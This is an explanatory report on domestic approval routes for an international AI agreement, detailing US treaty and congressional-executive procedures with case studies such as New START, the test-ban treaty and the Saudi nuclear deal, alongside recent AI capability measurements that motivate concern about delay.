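# Domestic approval routes for an international AI agreement: speed, durability and reversibility in the United States, the European Union and China

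## What domestic approval does and why its timing matters for AI

Domestic approval is the step at which a state's institutions authorise an international agreement that its government has negotiated. International law leaves each state to decide who gives that approval, and practice varies widely. In the United States, the president may seek the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, rely on a majority vote in both houses of Congress, or act alone. In the European Union, the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member governments, adopts a decision to conclude the agreement, usually with the European Parliament's consent. In China, the State Council, the central government's cabinet, approves some agreements, while the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC) decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The route affects how soon an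 agreement becomes binding and how easily a later government can leave it.

The question has only recently become practical for AI. As of December 2026, the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, while the only AI agreements between the US and China are understandings between their leaders. A binding agreement covering the countries where companies build the most capable models would need domestic approval in the US and China, and probably in the EU as well.

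### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators of an international agreement carry a document, called "full powers", showing that they may speak for their state. They agree on a text and sign it. Signing can bind a state at once if the parties want it to, and many routine agreements work that way. For more important agreements, signing fixes the text and shows that the state intends to join, and the government then seeks approval at home.

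After domestic approval, the government must still tell its partners that the state consents to be bound, normally by exchanging or depositing a formal instrument, before the agreement can bind it. Strictly speaking, this step is ratification, although politicians and newspapers often use the word for the vote that comes before it. The agreement enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, which may be a fixed date or a minimum number of ratifications.

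Delay can occur at any of these points, and a slow legislature is only the most visible cause. A government may sign an agreement and then not submit it for approval for years. It may win the vote but delay depositing its instrument of ratification until domestic law is ready. Or it may complete all its own steps and then wait for other states.

The treaty that codifies these stages passed through them slowly. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) came out of a conference that sat for about fifteen weeks over the springs of 1968 and 1969. Delegates adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. Britain deposited its ratification on 25 June 1971, according to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the official British printing. But the Convention needed 35 ratifications, and it entered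 into force only on 27 January 1980, more than eight and a half years after Britain deposited its ratification.

An AI agreement may change little inside a country even after it enters into force. Many promises about AI concern what companies do, and a company usually has a duty only once domestic law creates one. Such legislation is scarce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. A government without such a requirement could ratify an agreement on testing and still have no statute to make developers test their models.

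### The Vienna rules

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a protocol, a pact or an exchange of letters can qualify. US law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements approved by one route. An Article II treaty, named after the article of the Constitution that provides for it, is an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present consent. A congressional-executive agreement rests on ordinary legislation, which Congress may pass before or after the negotiations. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's constitutional powers. All three are treaties in the Vienna sense. A political commitment is a promise that governments do not intend to be binding under international law, so it is not a treaty in either sense.

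Seven articles of the Convention matter for what follows.

- Under Article 14, a state consents through ratification when, for example, the treaty provides for it or the state's representative signed subject to ratification.
- Article 18 obliges a state that has signed subject to ratification to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.
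- Article 25 permits provisional application, in which states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way.
- Article 27 bars a party from pleading its own domestic law as a justification for failing to perform.
- Under Article 46, a state cannot undo its consent by pointing to a breach of its domestic rules on who may conclude treaties, unless the breach was manifest and the rule was one of fundamental importance.
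- Article 54 allows termination or withdrawal on the terms that the treaty lays down, or at any time with the consent of all the parties.
- Article 56 deals with treaties that have no exit terms: a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

Under Articles 27 and 46, a state's approval route hardly matters to other states. An agreement that a US president makes alone binds the US in international law as fully as one that the Senate has approved, and a partner need not inquire closely into whether the president chose the right procedure. The route matters almost entirely within the state, where it affects who must agree before the state joins, whether courts and agencies can apply the agreement, and who can withdraw the state from it.

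Article 18 could matter a good deal for AI because much can happen in the field between signature and ratification. Suppose states signed a ban on a certain kind of training run. A signatory that rushed to complete such a run before ratifying would struggle to defend itself under Article 18, though lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends.

The US signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. The State Department nonetheless accepts many of its provisions as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. China acceded in 1997. The Convention covers only states, so the EU follows the corresponding rules as custom.

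### Speed, durability and reversibility

People debating approval routes tend to call one "stronger" than another, which conflates at least three properties: speed, durability and reversibility. Speed here means the time from signature to consent to be bound. It excludes later steps because they often depend on other states. Durability is how long a commitment actually lasts. Reversibility is how few people and steps it takes to end the commitment lawfully.

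Durability is how long a commitment lasts in practice, while reversibility is how easily the law allows a party to leave it, and the two can vary independently. A commitment that one official could end with a letter may survive for decades because every holder of the office prefers to keep it. A commitment that took a supermajority to approve may be just as easy to leave if the constitution lets the executive withdraw without anyone else's approval.

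The Vienna Convention shows why speed, durability and reversibility need to be measured separately. Britain consented within 25 months of the opening for signature, while the US has not consented in 56 years. Britain's early consent did not lead to a short-lived commitment, since the Convention has been in force for more than 46 years. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* counted 118 parties in February 2026. The Convention's long life is poor evidence about reversibility, because there are two possible reasons parties have stayed. The text has no withdrawal clause, which makes leaving awkward, but a treaty about how to make treaties also gives its parties little reason to leave. The record alone doesn't show which reason explains their staying. Any comparison of how long agreements last has the same problem, because governments choose the approval route and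 the subject together.

### Why months matter

A delay of a year or two between signature and consent is an annoyance for most international agreements, but two sets of measurements from 2026 suggest that it could be more serious for AI.

In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model from Anthropic. AISI tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated computer network (a "cyber range") for models to attack. The attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

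AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had got through it without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

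The two results are not directly comparable, because the ranges differ, AISI had switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. Still, models went from a first, patchy success against a weak network to reliable success against a hardened one in less than eight months.

A different AISI measure does show a trend. It tracks the length of cyber task (in expert working time) that a model completes with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of 8 months the previous November. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that two newer models were well ahead of both trends. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over a delay of *t* months.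 Over one year, that is a factor of nearly six at the faster rate and nearly three at the slower one. Over 25 months, the British figure for the Vienna Convention, it is about forty or about nine. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, and the upper end rests on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The calculations still give an idea of how far the technology could advance beyond what an agreement's negotiators had in mind.

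The other measurements concern AI research itself, which could speed up further if AI systems did more of the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) complete research assignments without human intervention. The share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning to hand over more suitable work rather than from better models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also found that benchmark scores at Anthropic were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Rundown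 AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR thought AI assistance probably caused most of that acceleration, though it had not tested this in a controlled experiment.

In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making strong progress towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If governments signed an agreement in December 2026 and consented to it as fast as Britain did to the Vienna Convention, the agreement would bind them in January 2029 at the earliest.

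The fastest route is not necessarily the best one. How quickly an agreement becomes outdated depends largely on its content. A numerical threshold for dangerous capability may be out of date before any parliament votes on it, whereas a duty to test models and report incidents could stay relevant for several generations of models. Negotiators can also use Article 25 to put urgent parts into effect early. Some of the time that approval takes goes into work that has to happen anyway, such as writing the domestic law that companies will have to follow.

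### What politicians and the UN are asking for

On 23 September 2026, the day before a planned summit between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping, 17 US senators wrote to Trump calling for a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier AI (the most advanced models), with technical means of verifying that both sides complied. Given the pace of the technology, they wrote, "we cannot delay our pursuit of diplomatic efforts to mitigate its risks" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development and cited the nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent for verification.

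Any of the three US approval routes can produce a "formal agreement," so the phrase leaves the route open. The most demanding route, an Article II treaty, would need 67 votes in a full Senate. The 17 senators who signed are all Democrats, which gives some idea of how difficult that would be.

The United Nations has made a wider call. At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).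 Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that states needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

A "framework" might be a treaty or a political commitment. A political commitment could be ready the day leaders endorsed it, but it would not legally bind any state. If it were a treaty, negotiators would spend the year producing a text, and the approval procedures in each capital would still not have started in November 2027.

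## US treaties approved by two-thirds of the Senate

An Article II treaty needs the support of the president and two-thirds of the senators present; the House of Representatives has no vote. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a legal guide for members of Congress, cites estimates that more than 90 percent of US international agreements are instead executive agreements, which do not need that Senate vote. But Article II treaties remain the usual route for arms control, which the 17 senators cited as a precedent in their letter to Trump.

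### From signature to ratification

After a treaty is signed, the president decides whether to send it to the Senate, with no deadline. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging George W. Bush to submit the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention. As president, Obama had still not submitted it by 2012, according to *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, a statistical study from about that year. A president may hold a treaty back because a few senators are likely to fight it or because other business seems more urgent.

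A treaty that reaches the Senate goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, whose chair largely controls whether it gets a hearing and a vote. The committee can recommend the treaty, oppose it, pass it on without a recommendation or do nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, but treaties stay pending until the Senate disposes of them or agrees to return them to the president. A treaty can therefore stall without being rejected, and some have been pending for decades. If the full Senate has not finished with a treaty by the end of a Congress, however, the committee must report it again.

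The majority leader then has to find time for the treaty on the Senate floor. The leader can ask for unanimous consent, which takes minutes but fails if a single senator objects. Otherwise, opponents can prolong the debate until 60 senators vote to limit it (a step called cloture), after which up to 30 more hours of debate may follow. A treaty with 67 supporters has enough votes for cloture, so its opponents can't defeat it by prolonging the debate. But they can use up several days of floor time, and a majority leader may decide that the treaty isn't worth that much time.

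Senators can amend the treaty's text by simple majority, but the other country would then have to accept the change. They more often attach terms to the resolution of advice and consent, the document on which they finally vote. The Senate calls this a "resolution of ratification", although the president ratifies the treaty. Mulligan distinguishes reservations, which change US obligations, from understandings, which give the US interpretation of a provision, and declarations, which state the Senate's position on a related issue. Other conditions may require the president to report to Congress or certify something before ratifying. Each term needs only a simple majority, but the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds.

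If the resolution passes, the treaty returns to the president, who can ratify it only by accepting the Senate's terms. The president may decline to ratify, or wait until Congress passes any domestic law the treaty requires.

### Counting to two-thirds

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. In a full Senate that is 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Because the rule requires at least two votes in favour for every vote against, a treaty's supporters gain more from persuading an opponent to stay away than from finding one more supporter.

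The Senate had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents on 3 December 2026, according to Yeas & Nays' record of that day's roll call, *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). If all 100 senators voted, a treaty that every Republican supported would need 14 more votes, and one that every Democrat and independent supported would need 20 Republican votes. These numbers may change in January 2027, when the senators elected in November take their seats. But neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so in practice a treaty needs votes from both.

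### How long treaties wait

The Senate can approve a treaty quickly, but this is unusual. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* gives the example of the protocols admitting new members to NATO, which the US signed in March 2003. Bush submitted them in April, and the Senate consented in May. The paper's data cover 352 multilateral treaties that the US signed after 1945 and that were still going through the process after 1967. Presidents submitted 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. About three-quarters of the 352 were eventually ratified, and the Senate stage took two years on average. The longest waits were 43 years for submission and 41 years for ratification.

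The averages probably understate the delays, because they appear to leave out treaties that were still waiting. Times also vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than four years for the Senate stage and about four years for submission. The typical treaty therefore moves faster than the average, while a minority get stuck for a very long time.

According to *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, much of the delay comes from competition for senators' time rather than from opposition. Presidents took longer to submit treaties when their party held more seats in Congress, presumably because they preferred to use their majorities to pass domestic laws. The Senate moved more than 50 percent faster in the last year of a president's second term, when there was less domestic legislation to pass. That would make 2028 a relatively good year for an AI treaty, though the data contain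 only three such years, and in one of them a single committee staff member had set out to clear the backlog. Treaties also spent about two and a half more years in the Senate when the committee chair was one standard deviation more conservative.

These figures are only a rough guide to a US-China treaty on AI. The study leaves out bilateral treaties because most of them are routine tax or extradition agreements, which the Senate often approves in batches. A bilateral AI treaty would not be routine, but it could be approved faster than the multilateral average if the president made it a priority.

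The record got worse after the period that the study covers. Taylor (2019), a former lawyer for the Foreign Relations Committee, describes the decline in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*. In December 2012, shortly before Taylor arrived, the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five short of the 66 votes needed with 99 senators voting. Every Democrat and independent voted for it. Several Republicans who had signalled support changed their minds after a campaign by a homeschooling association, which argued, wrongly according to Taylor, that the treaty would interfere with parents' right to teach their children at home.

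The committee tried again in the next Congress, with two hearings, 13 witnesses and a resolution containing three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations. Its staff settled the homeschooling issue, but opponents raised other arguments, and the treaty never had the votes to pass the full Senate.

From 2013 to 2018 the Senate approved 17 other treaties by unanimous consent, on subjects such as extradition, fisheries and maritime boundaries. Staff picked treaties that nobody would oppose and tried to keep them out of public view. The only treaty that took up floor time was Montenegro's admission to NATO, which the Senate approved by 97 votes to 2 in March 2017. A treaty on frontier AI could hardly go unnoticed, so it would need the long procedure, which Taylor found Senate leaders had little desire to use.

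Broad support does not guarantee a vote, as a tax treaty with Chile showed. The two governments signed it on 4 February 2010, and Obama submitted it to the Senate in May 2012. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it in 2014, 2016, 2022 and 2023, each time almost unanimously, according to *The Senate Provides Its Advice and Consent to Ratification* (2023). One senator, Rand Paul, held up the vote. He opposed all tax treaties because they let governments exchange information about taxpayers. When the committee's chair, Robert Menendez, asked for unanimous consent to approve the Chile treaty, Paul objected, according to Roll Call's *Tax Treaties at Standstill in Senate Over Privacy Issues* (2014).

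Paul could not stop a vote if the majority leader was willing to spend the time on it, and in 2023 Chuck Schumer was willing. Chile has the world's largest lithium reserves, and senators worried that Chinese companies would have an advantage there over American ones. After an 11-year wait, the Senate dealt with the treaty in a week. According to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*, the Senate took up the treaty on 15 June, voted 97–2 for cloture on 21 June and approved it 95–2 the next day.

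The delay also made the text outdated. Congress rewrote US international tax rules in 2017, so the Senate added two reservations to fit the new law, and Chile's legislature, which had approved the treaty in 2015, had to approve it again. The treaty entered into force on 19 December 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US-Chile Tax Treaty Enters Into Force After Decade Plus of Delay* (2023) reported, nearly 14 years after signature. An AI treaty could need similar changes after a much shorter delay.

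The Senate may not have approved a treaty since the one with Chile. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* lists treaties by latest action. In August 2026 it had only three entries more recent than Chile, and all three appear to be new submissions rather than approvals.

### New START

The Senate approved the nuclear arms treaty New START far faster than the Chile treaty, though with much less support. Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. It capped each country's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and its deployed missiles and bombers at 700. The administration had a reason to hurry because verification had lapsed when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009, and New START would restore it.

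Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican, was at first the most important senator in the debate over New START. He made clear that his position depended on the budget for the laboratories and factories that maintain US nuclear weapons. In May 2010 the administration promised these facilities another $10 billion over ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in September by 14 votes to 4, with three Republicans in favour.

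Then the Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections. On 16 November, Kyl said that he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty before the new members arrived. "The price for New START just went up," a Senate staff member told the association's magazine. If the administration waited, the committee would have to approve the treaty again and the new Senate would have more potential opponents. Obama decided to press for a vote in December without Kyl's support.

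Floor debate began in mid-December, after a 66–32 vote to take up the treaty. Republicans proposed several changes to the text, including one from John McCain to remove a passage in the preamble linking offensive and defensive weapons. The treaty's supporters defeated all of them, arguing that any change would have to be renegotiated with Russia, but accepted four amendments, in modified form, to the resolution of advice and consent. The Senate voted 67–28 for cloture on 21 December and approved the treaty 71–26 the next day. With three senators absent, 65 votes would have been enough. All 56 Democrats, both independents and 13 Republicans voted in favour. Kyl and McCain voted against it, although the Senate had accepted an amendment from each of them on missile defence or modernisation.

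The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) gives the full terms of the resolution. Before the treaty could enter into force, the president had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace the country's nuclear bombers, missiles and submarines, and to request full funding for two new nuclear facilities. If Congress later provided less money than the ten-year plan called for, the president had to report how to make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. Other conditions required the president to certify each year that the US could monitor Russian compliance, to seek talks on shorter-range nuclear weapons and to tell Russia that American missile defence would continue. These conditions bound the president without changing what Russia had agreed to.

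Sceptical senators could demand similar assurances in return for supporting an AI treaty, such as money for domestic computing capacity or for monitoring the other side. The promises to Kyl did not win his vote, but other Republicans cared about the same things. In another part of that day's Congressional Record (2010), Johnny Isakson, who voted for the treaty, thanked the committee's leaders for amendments that protected missile defence and modernisation, the two points in dispute.

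New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, ten months after it was signed. This is fast for a contested treaty, and it required more than a week of the Senate's time and a president willing to risk a public defeat. Ten months might still be slow for AI. The length of cyber task that models can complete would more than quadruple in that time at the faster of the UK AI Security Institute's two estimated rates.

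New START was to last ten years, with an option to extend it for up to five more. The Senate had approved that option with the rest of the treaty, so Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin could extend the treaty in early 2021, two weeks after Biden took office, without a new Senate vote. Negotiators of an AI treaty could include a similar option to make renewal quick.

However, an extension clause cannot keep a treaty working if relations break down. Russia suspended its participation in inspections in 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government's compliance report for 2024 judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times that year. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the US never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang,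 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead. At the end of September 2026 there was still no replacement, and a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

New START lasted as long as its text allowed. That does not show how treaties in general compare with other US agreements, or whether a president can leave a treaty early without the Senate.

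### The test-ban treaty

Outright rejection is rare, because supporters usually avoid a vote they expect to lose. The best-known modern exception is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Bill Clinton signed in September 1996 and submitted a year later. Jesse Helms, the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it and refused to hold hearings. Democrats spent much of 1999 demanding action, and at the end of September the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered them a vote within days. They accepted before they had the votes, and Republican Senator Jon Kyl had already been quietly gathering opponents.

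When Clinton and the Democratic leaders realised that they would lose, they asked to postpone the vote, but some Republicans refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". The treaty would have failed even if approval had required only a simple majority.

After the vote, the treaty went back to the committee, where it is still pending. It cannot enter into force for any country until 44 named states have ratified it, and the US is one of those that have not. An AI treaty that made entry into force depend on American ratification would let 34 senators block it for every other party.

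### When both houses have to vote

The Senate's consent lets the president bind the US internationally, but it does not always change domestic law. A self-executing treaty becomes domestic law without further legislation and has the same rank as a federal statute. A treaty that is not self-executing still binds the US internationally, but courts have nothing to enforce until Congress passes implementing legislation. The Chile treaty was self-executing, as tax treaties normally are.

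The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas. Police there had not told him of his treaty right to contact the Mexican consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the US had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. The US had promised in the UN Charter to comply with that court's decisions, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to do so. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. The majority read the Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply" as a promise of future action by governments rather than an instruction to judges. It also held that a president alone cannot turn such a promise into domestic law. Congress passed no implementing law in time, and Texas executed Medellín that August, although the US was still bound internationally.

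A treaty limiting AI training would probably run into the same problem. Its central promise would be something like an undertaking by each government to prevent companies on its territory from training certain models without permission, which closely resembles the wording in *Medellín*. Clearer drafting would only partly solve this. Under long-standing doctrine, a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, and only Congress can fund inspectors. Existing statutes might cover some duties, such as controls on chip exports, but a licensing system for training runs would almost certainly need a new statute.

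If the treaty required implementing legislation, it would need a majority in the House as well as two-thirds of the Senate, and the statute would normally need 60 senators to get past a filibuster. According to *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, treaties that required such legislation took over two years longer to get through the Senate, an increase of roughly 55 percent. This figure covers only the wait for ratification, so the process takes longer still if Congress leaves the legislation until afterwards.

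When a treaty needs an implementing statute, the president can wait for Congress to pass it, which delays ratification, or ratify first, which leaves the US with an obligation it may be unable to carry out. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a country cannot use the lack of a domestic law to excuse a failure to comply. The US ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, about 18 months before Congress passed the implementing act as part of a large spending bill. Until then, the government lacked the full legal powers to make private chemical companies open their plants to international inspectors. It would have a similar problem with AI developers if it ratified an AI treaty and Congress were slow to pass the implementing law.

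### What the treaty power adds

One argument for seeking a two-thirds Senate vote, even when both houses have to pass a law anyway, is that a treaty can support legislation that Congress could not otherwise pass. The Constitution gives Congress only certain powers and leaves the rest to the states.

The argument rests on *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could pass the laws necessary to implement a valid treaty, whether or not it could have passed them without the treaty. Congress had passed a law protecting migratory birds in 1913, but two federal courts held that the subject belonged to the states. The US then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri challenged the new law, and the Court upheld it.

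In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court could have overruled that decision. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six of them held that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover such a local crime, so they did not need to reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have held that a treaty cannot enlarge Congress's powers.

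*Missouri v. Holland* remains good law, but an AI treaty would seldom need it. Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which should cover chips, data centres and companies that train models for sale. The extra power that *Holland* gives Congress might matter in unusual cases, such as a person running a prohibited model at home for no commercial purpose. After *Bond*, Congress would have to state clearly that it meant to cover such a case. A treaty also cannot override constitutional rights, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). A ban on publishing a model's code would face the same free-speech challenge whether it rested on a treaty or on an ordinary statute.

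## US agreements approved by majorities in Congress

Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement by ordinary statute, which requires a majority in each house and the president's signature rather than two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way in November 1993, by 61 votes to 38. In 2012, the UN disability convention failed in the Senate with the same vote count because it was an Article II treaty and needed a two-thirds majority.

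Congress can approve an agreement after negotiators have finished it, authorise it before they start, or let it take effect by not objecting during a waiting period.

### Approval after the negotiations

The president signs the agreement on the understanding that Congress must approve it, then sends the text to both houses, usually with a draft bill. Both houses must pass the bill in identical form. The president then signs it into law and notifies the other country. A joint resolution goes through the same steps and has the same legal force. If Congress does nothing, the agreement never binds the US. Unlike a pending treaty, the bill expires when that Congress ends, and its supporters must introduce a new one.

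Under the Senate's ordinary rules, opponents can filibuster the bill, so its supporters need 60 votes to end debate. The bill must also pass the House, which makes this route less of a shortcut than it seems. The 60-vote requirement stays the same when senators are absent, but a treaty needs only two-thirds of those present, so both would need 60 votes if ten senators were absent.

Congress can still act quickly when both parties want an agreement. President George W. Bush sent Congress the required findings on a nuclear cooperation agreement with India on 10 September 2008 and signed the law approving it on 8 October, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). Congress had already held most of the debate in 2006, when it passed a law setting the terms for such an agreement.

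Congress has usually considered trade agreements under special rules, known as trade promotion authority or "fast track". It commits itself in advance to vote on a bill approving the agreement, without amendments or a filibuster. In return, the president must pursue objectives that Congress has set and consult its members during the talks. The most recent version gave the two houses no more than 90 days in session to finish, and the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. In June 2005 the Senate approved a trade agreement with Central American countries by 54 votes to 45, which would have been too few to end a filibuster. The bill approving an agreement also makes any necessary changes to domestic law, so the US does not join an agreement that it lacks the legal powers to carry out.

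The US made 16 free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020, and Congress approved all but the one with Jordan under fast track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

Fast track does not guarantee speed, however. The deadlines start only when the president submits the bill, and either house can change its own rules. The US and Colombia signed a trade agreement in November 2006. President Bush submitted it in April 2008 over the objections of House leaders, and the House voted 224–195 to suspend the deadline. Congress approved the agreement in October 2011, almost five years after the signing.

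Fast track expired in July 2021, and it covered only trade. An AI agreement would need its own fast-track statute, which would have to get past a filibuster. Some senators might find it easier to vote for a procedure than for a particular bargain with China.

### Authority granted in advance

When Congress authorises agreements in advance, a filibuster can stop only the authorising statute. Once that statute passes, the executive branch can negotiate and conclude any agreement within its terms, and the agreement takes effect without further action by Congress.

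Some of these statutes give the president great freedom, such as the Foreign Assistance Act, which allows military aid on whatever terms the president decides will strengthen US security and promote world peace. Others set detailed criteria. The CLOUD Act of 2018 authorises agreements that let foreign police request data directly from US technology companies, but only with countries that protect privacy and civil liberties well (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements (Part II)*, 2023). It also gives Congress 180 days to object. Advance authority does not ensure speed either, since the first CLOUD Act agreement, with Britain, took three years from signature to entry into force.

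No statute yet gives the president clear authority to accept limits on AI training. A president could use existing export controls to carry out a promise about chips. Relying on an old, general statute to restrict what American developers do at home would be riskier, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance.

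### The Saudi nuclear agreement

The Congressional Research Service calls the waiting-period version "report-and-wait". A current example is the nuclear cooperation agreement that the US signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026.

Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, a country needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States before American companies can sell it reactors or reactor fuel. The agreement must meet nine criteria meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. For example, the partner must promise to keep international safeguards on the material permanently and to get US consent before enriching it. The president must determine in writing that the agreement does not pose an unreasonable risk to US security. Congress also receives a State Department assessment of the agreement, with a classified annex.

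An agreement that meets all nine criteria may enter into force after the review unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. If the president has exempted an agreement from any of the criteria, it can enter into force only if Congress enacts a resolution of approval. The Saudi agreement meets all nine, so it may enter into force after the review if Congress does not act.

The review lasts 90 days of "continuous session": 30 for consultation with the foreign affairs committees and 60 for consideration by the full Congress. Weekends count, but long recesses may not. If a Congress adjourns for the last time before the 90 days are up, the count starts again.

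The US energy secretary signed the agreement on 20 July and the Saudi energy minister on 22 July, and the Trump administration submitted it to Congress on 24 August, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress* (Parks, 2026) reported that Congress was then in recess and that the 90 days would start when it returned. House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced theirs on 15 October.

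If a committee does not report such a resolution within 45 days, it moves to the floor automatically. This would explain why the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, in *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), promised a vote after 29 November, 45 days later. The senators expected the vote before 13 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*. That is the ninetieth day if the count began on 15 September.

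Opponents cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority of senators could pass it. If all 100 voted, the 47 Democrats and independents would need four Republicans to join them. The House would also have to pass it, and Trump could then veto it, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. So 34 senators, enough to block a treaty that the president wants, can also save a nuclear agreement that both houses have voted to reject.

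Before *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress could reject these agreements by a resolution that did not go to the president. In that deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision in this way. It must pass a law, which the president can veto.

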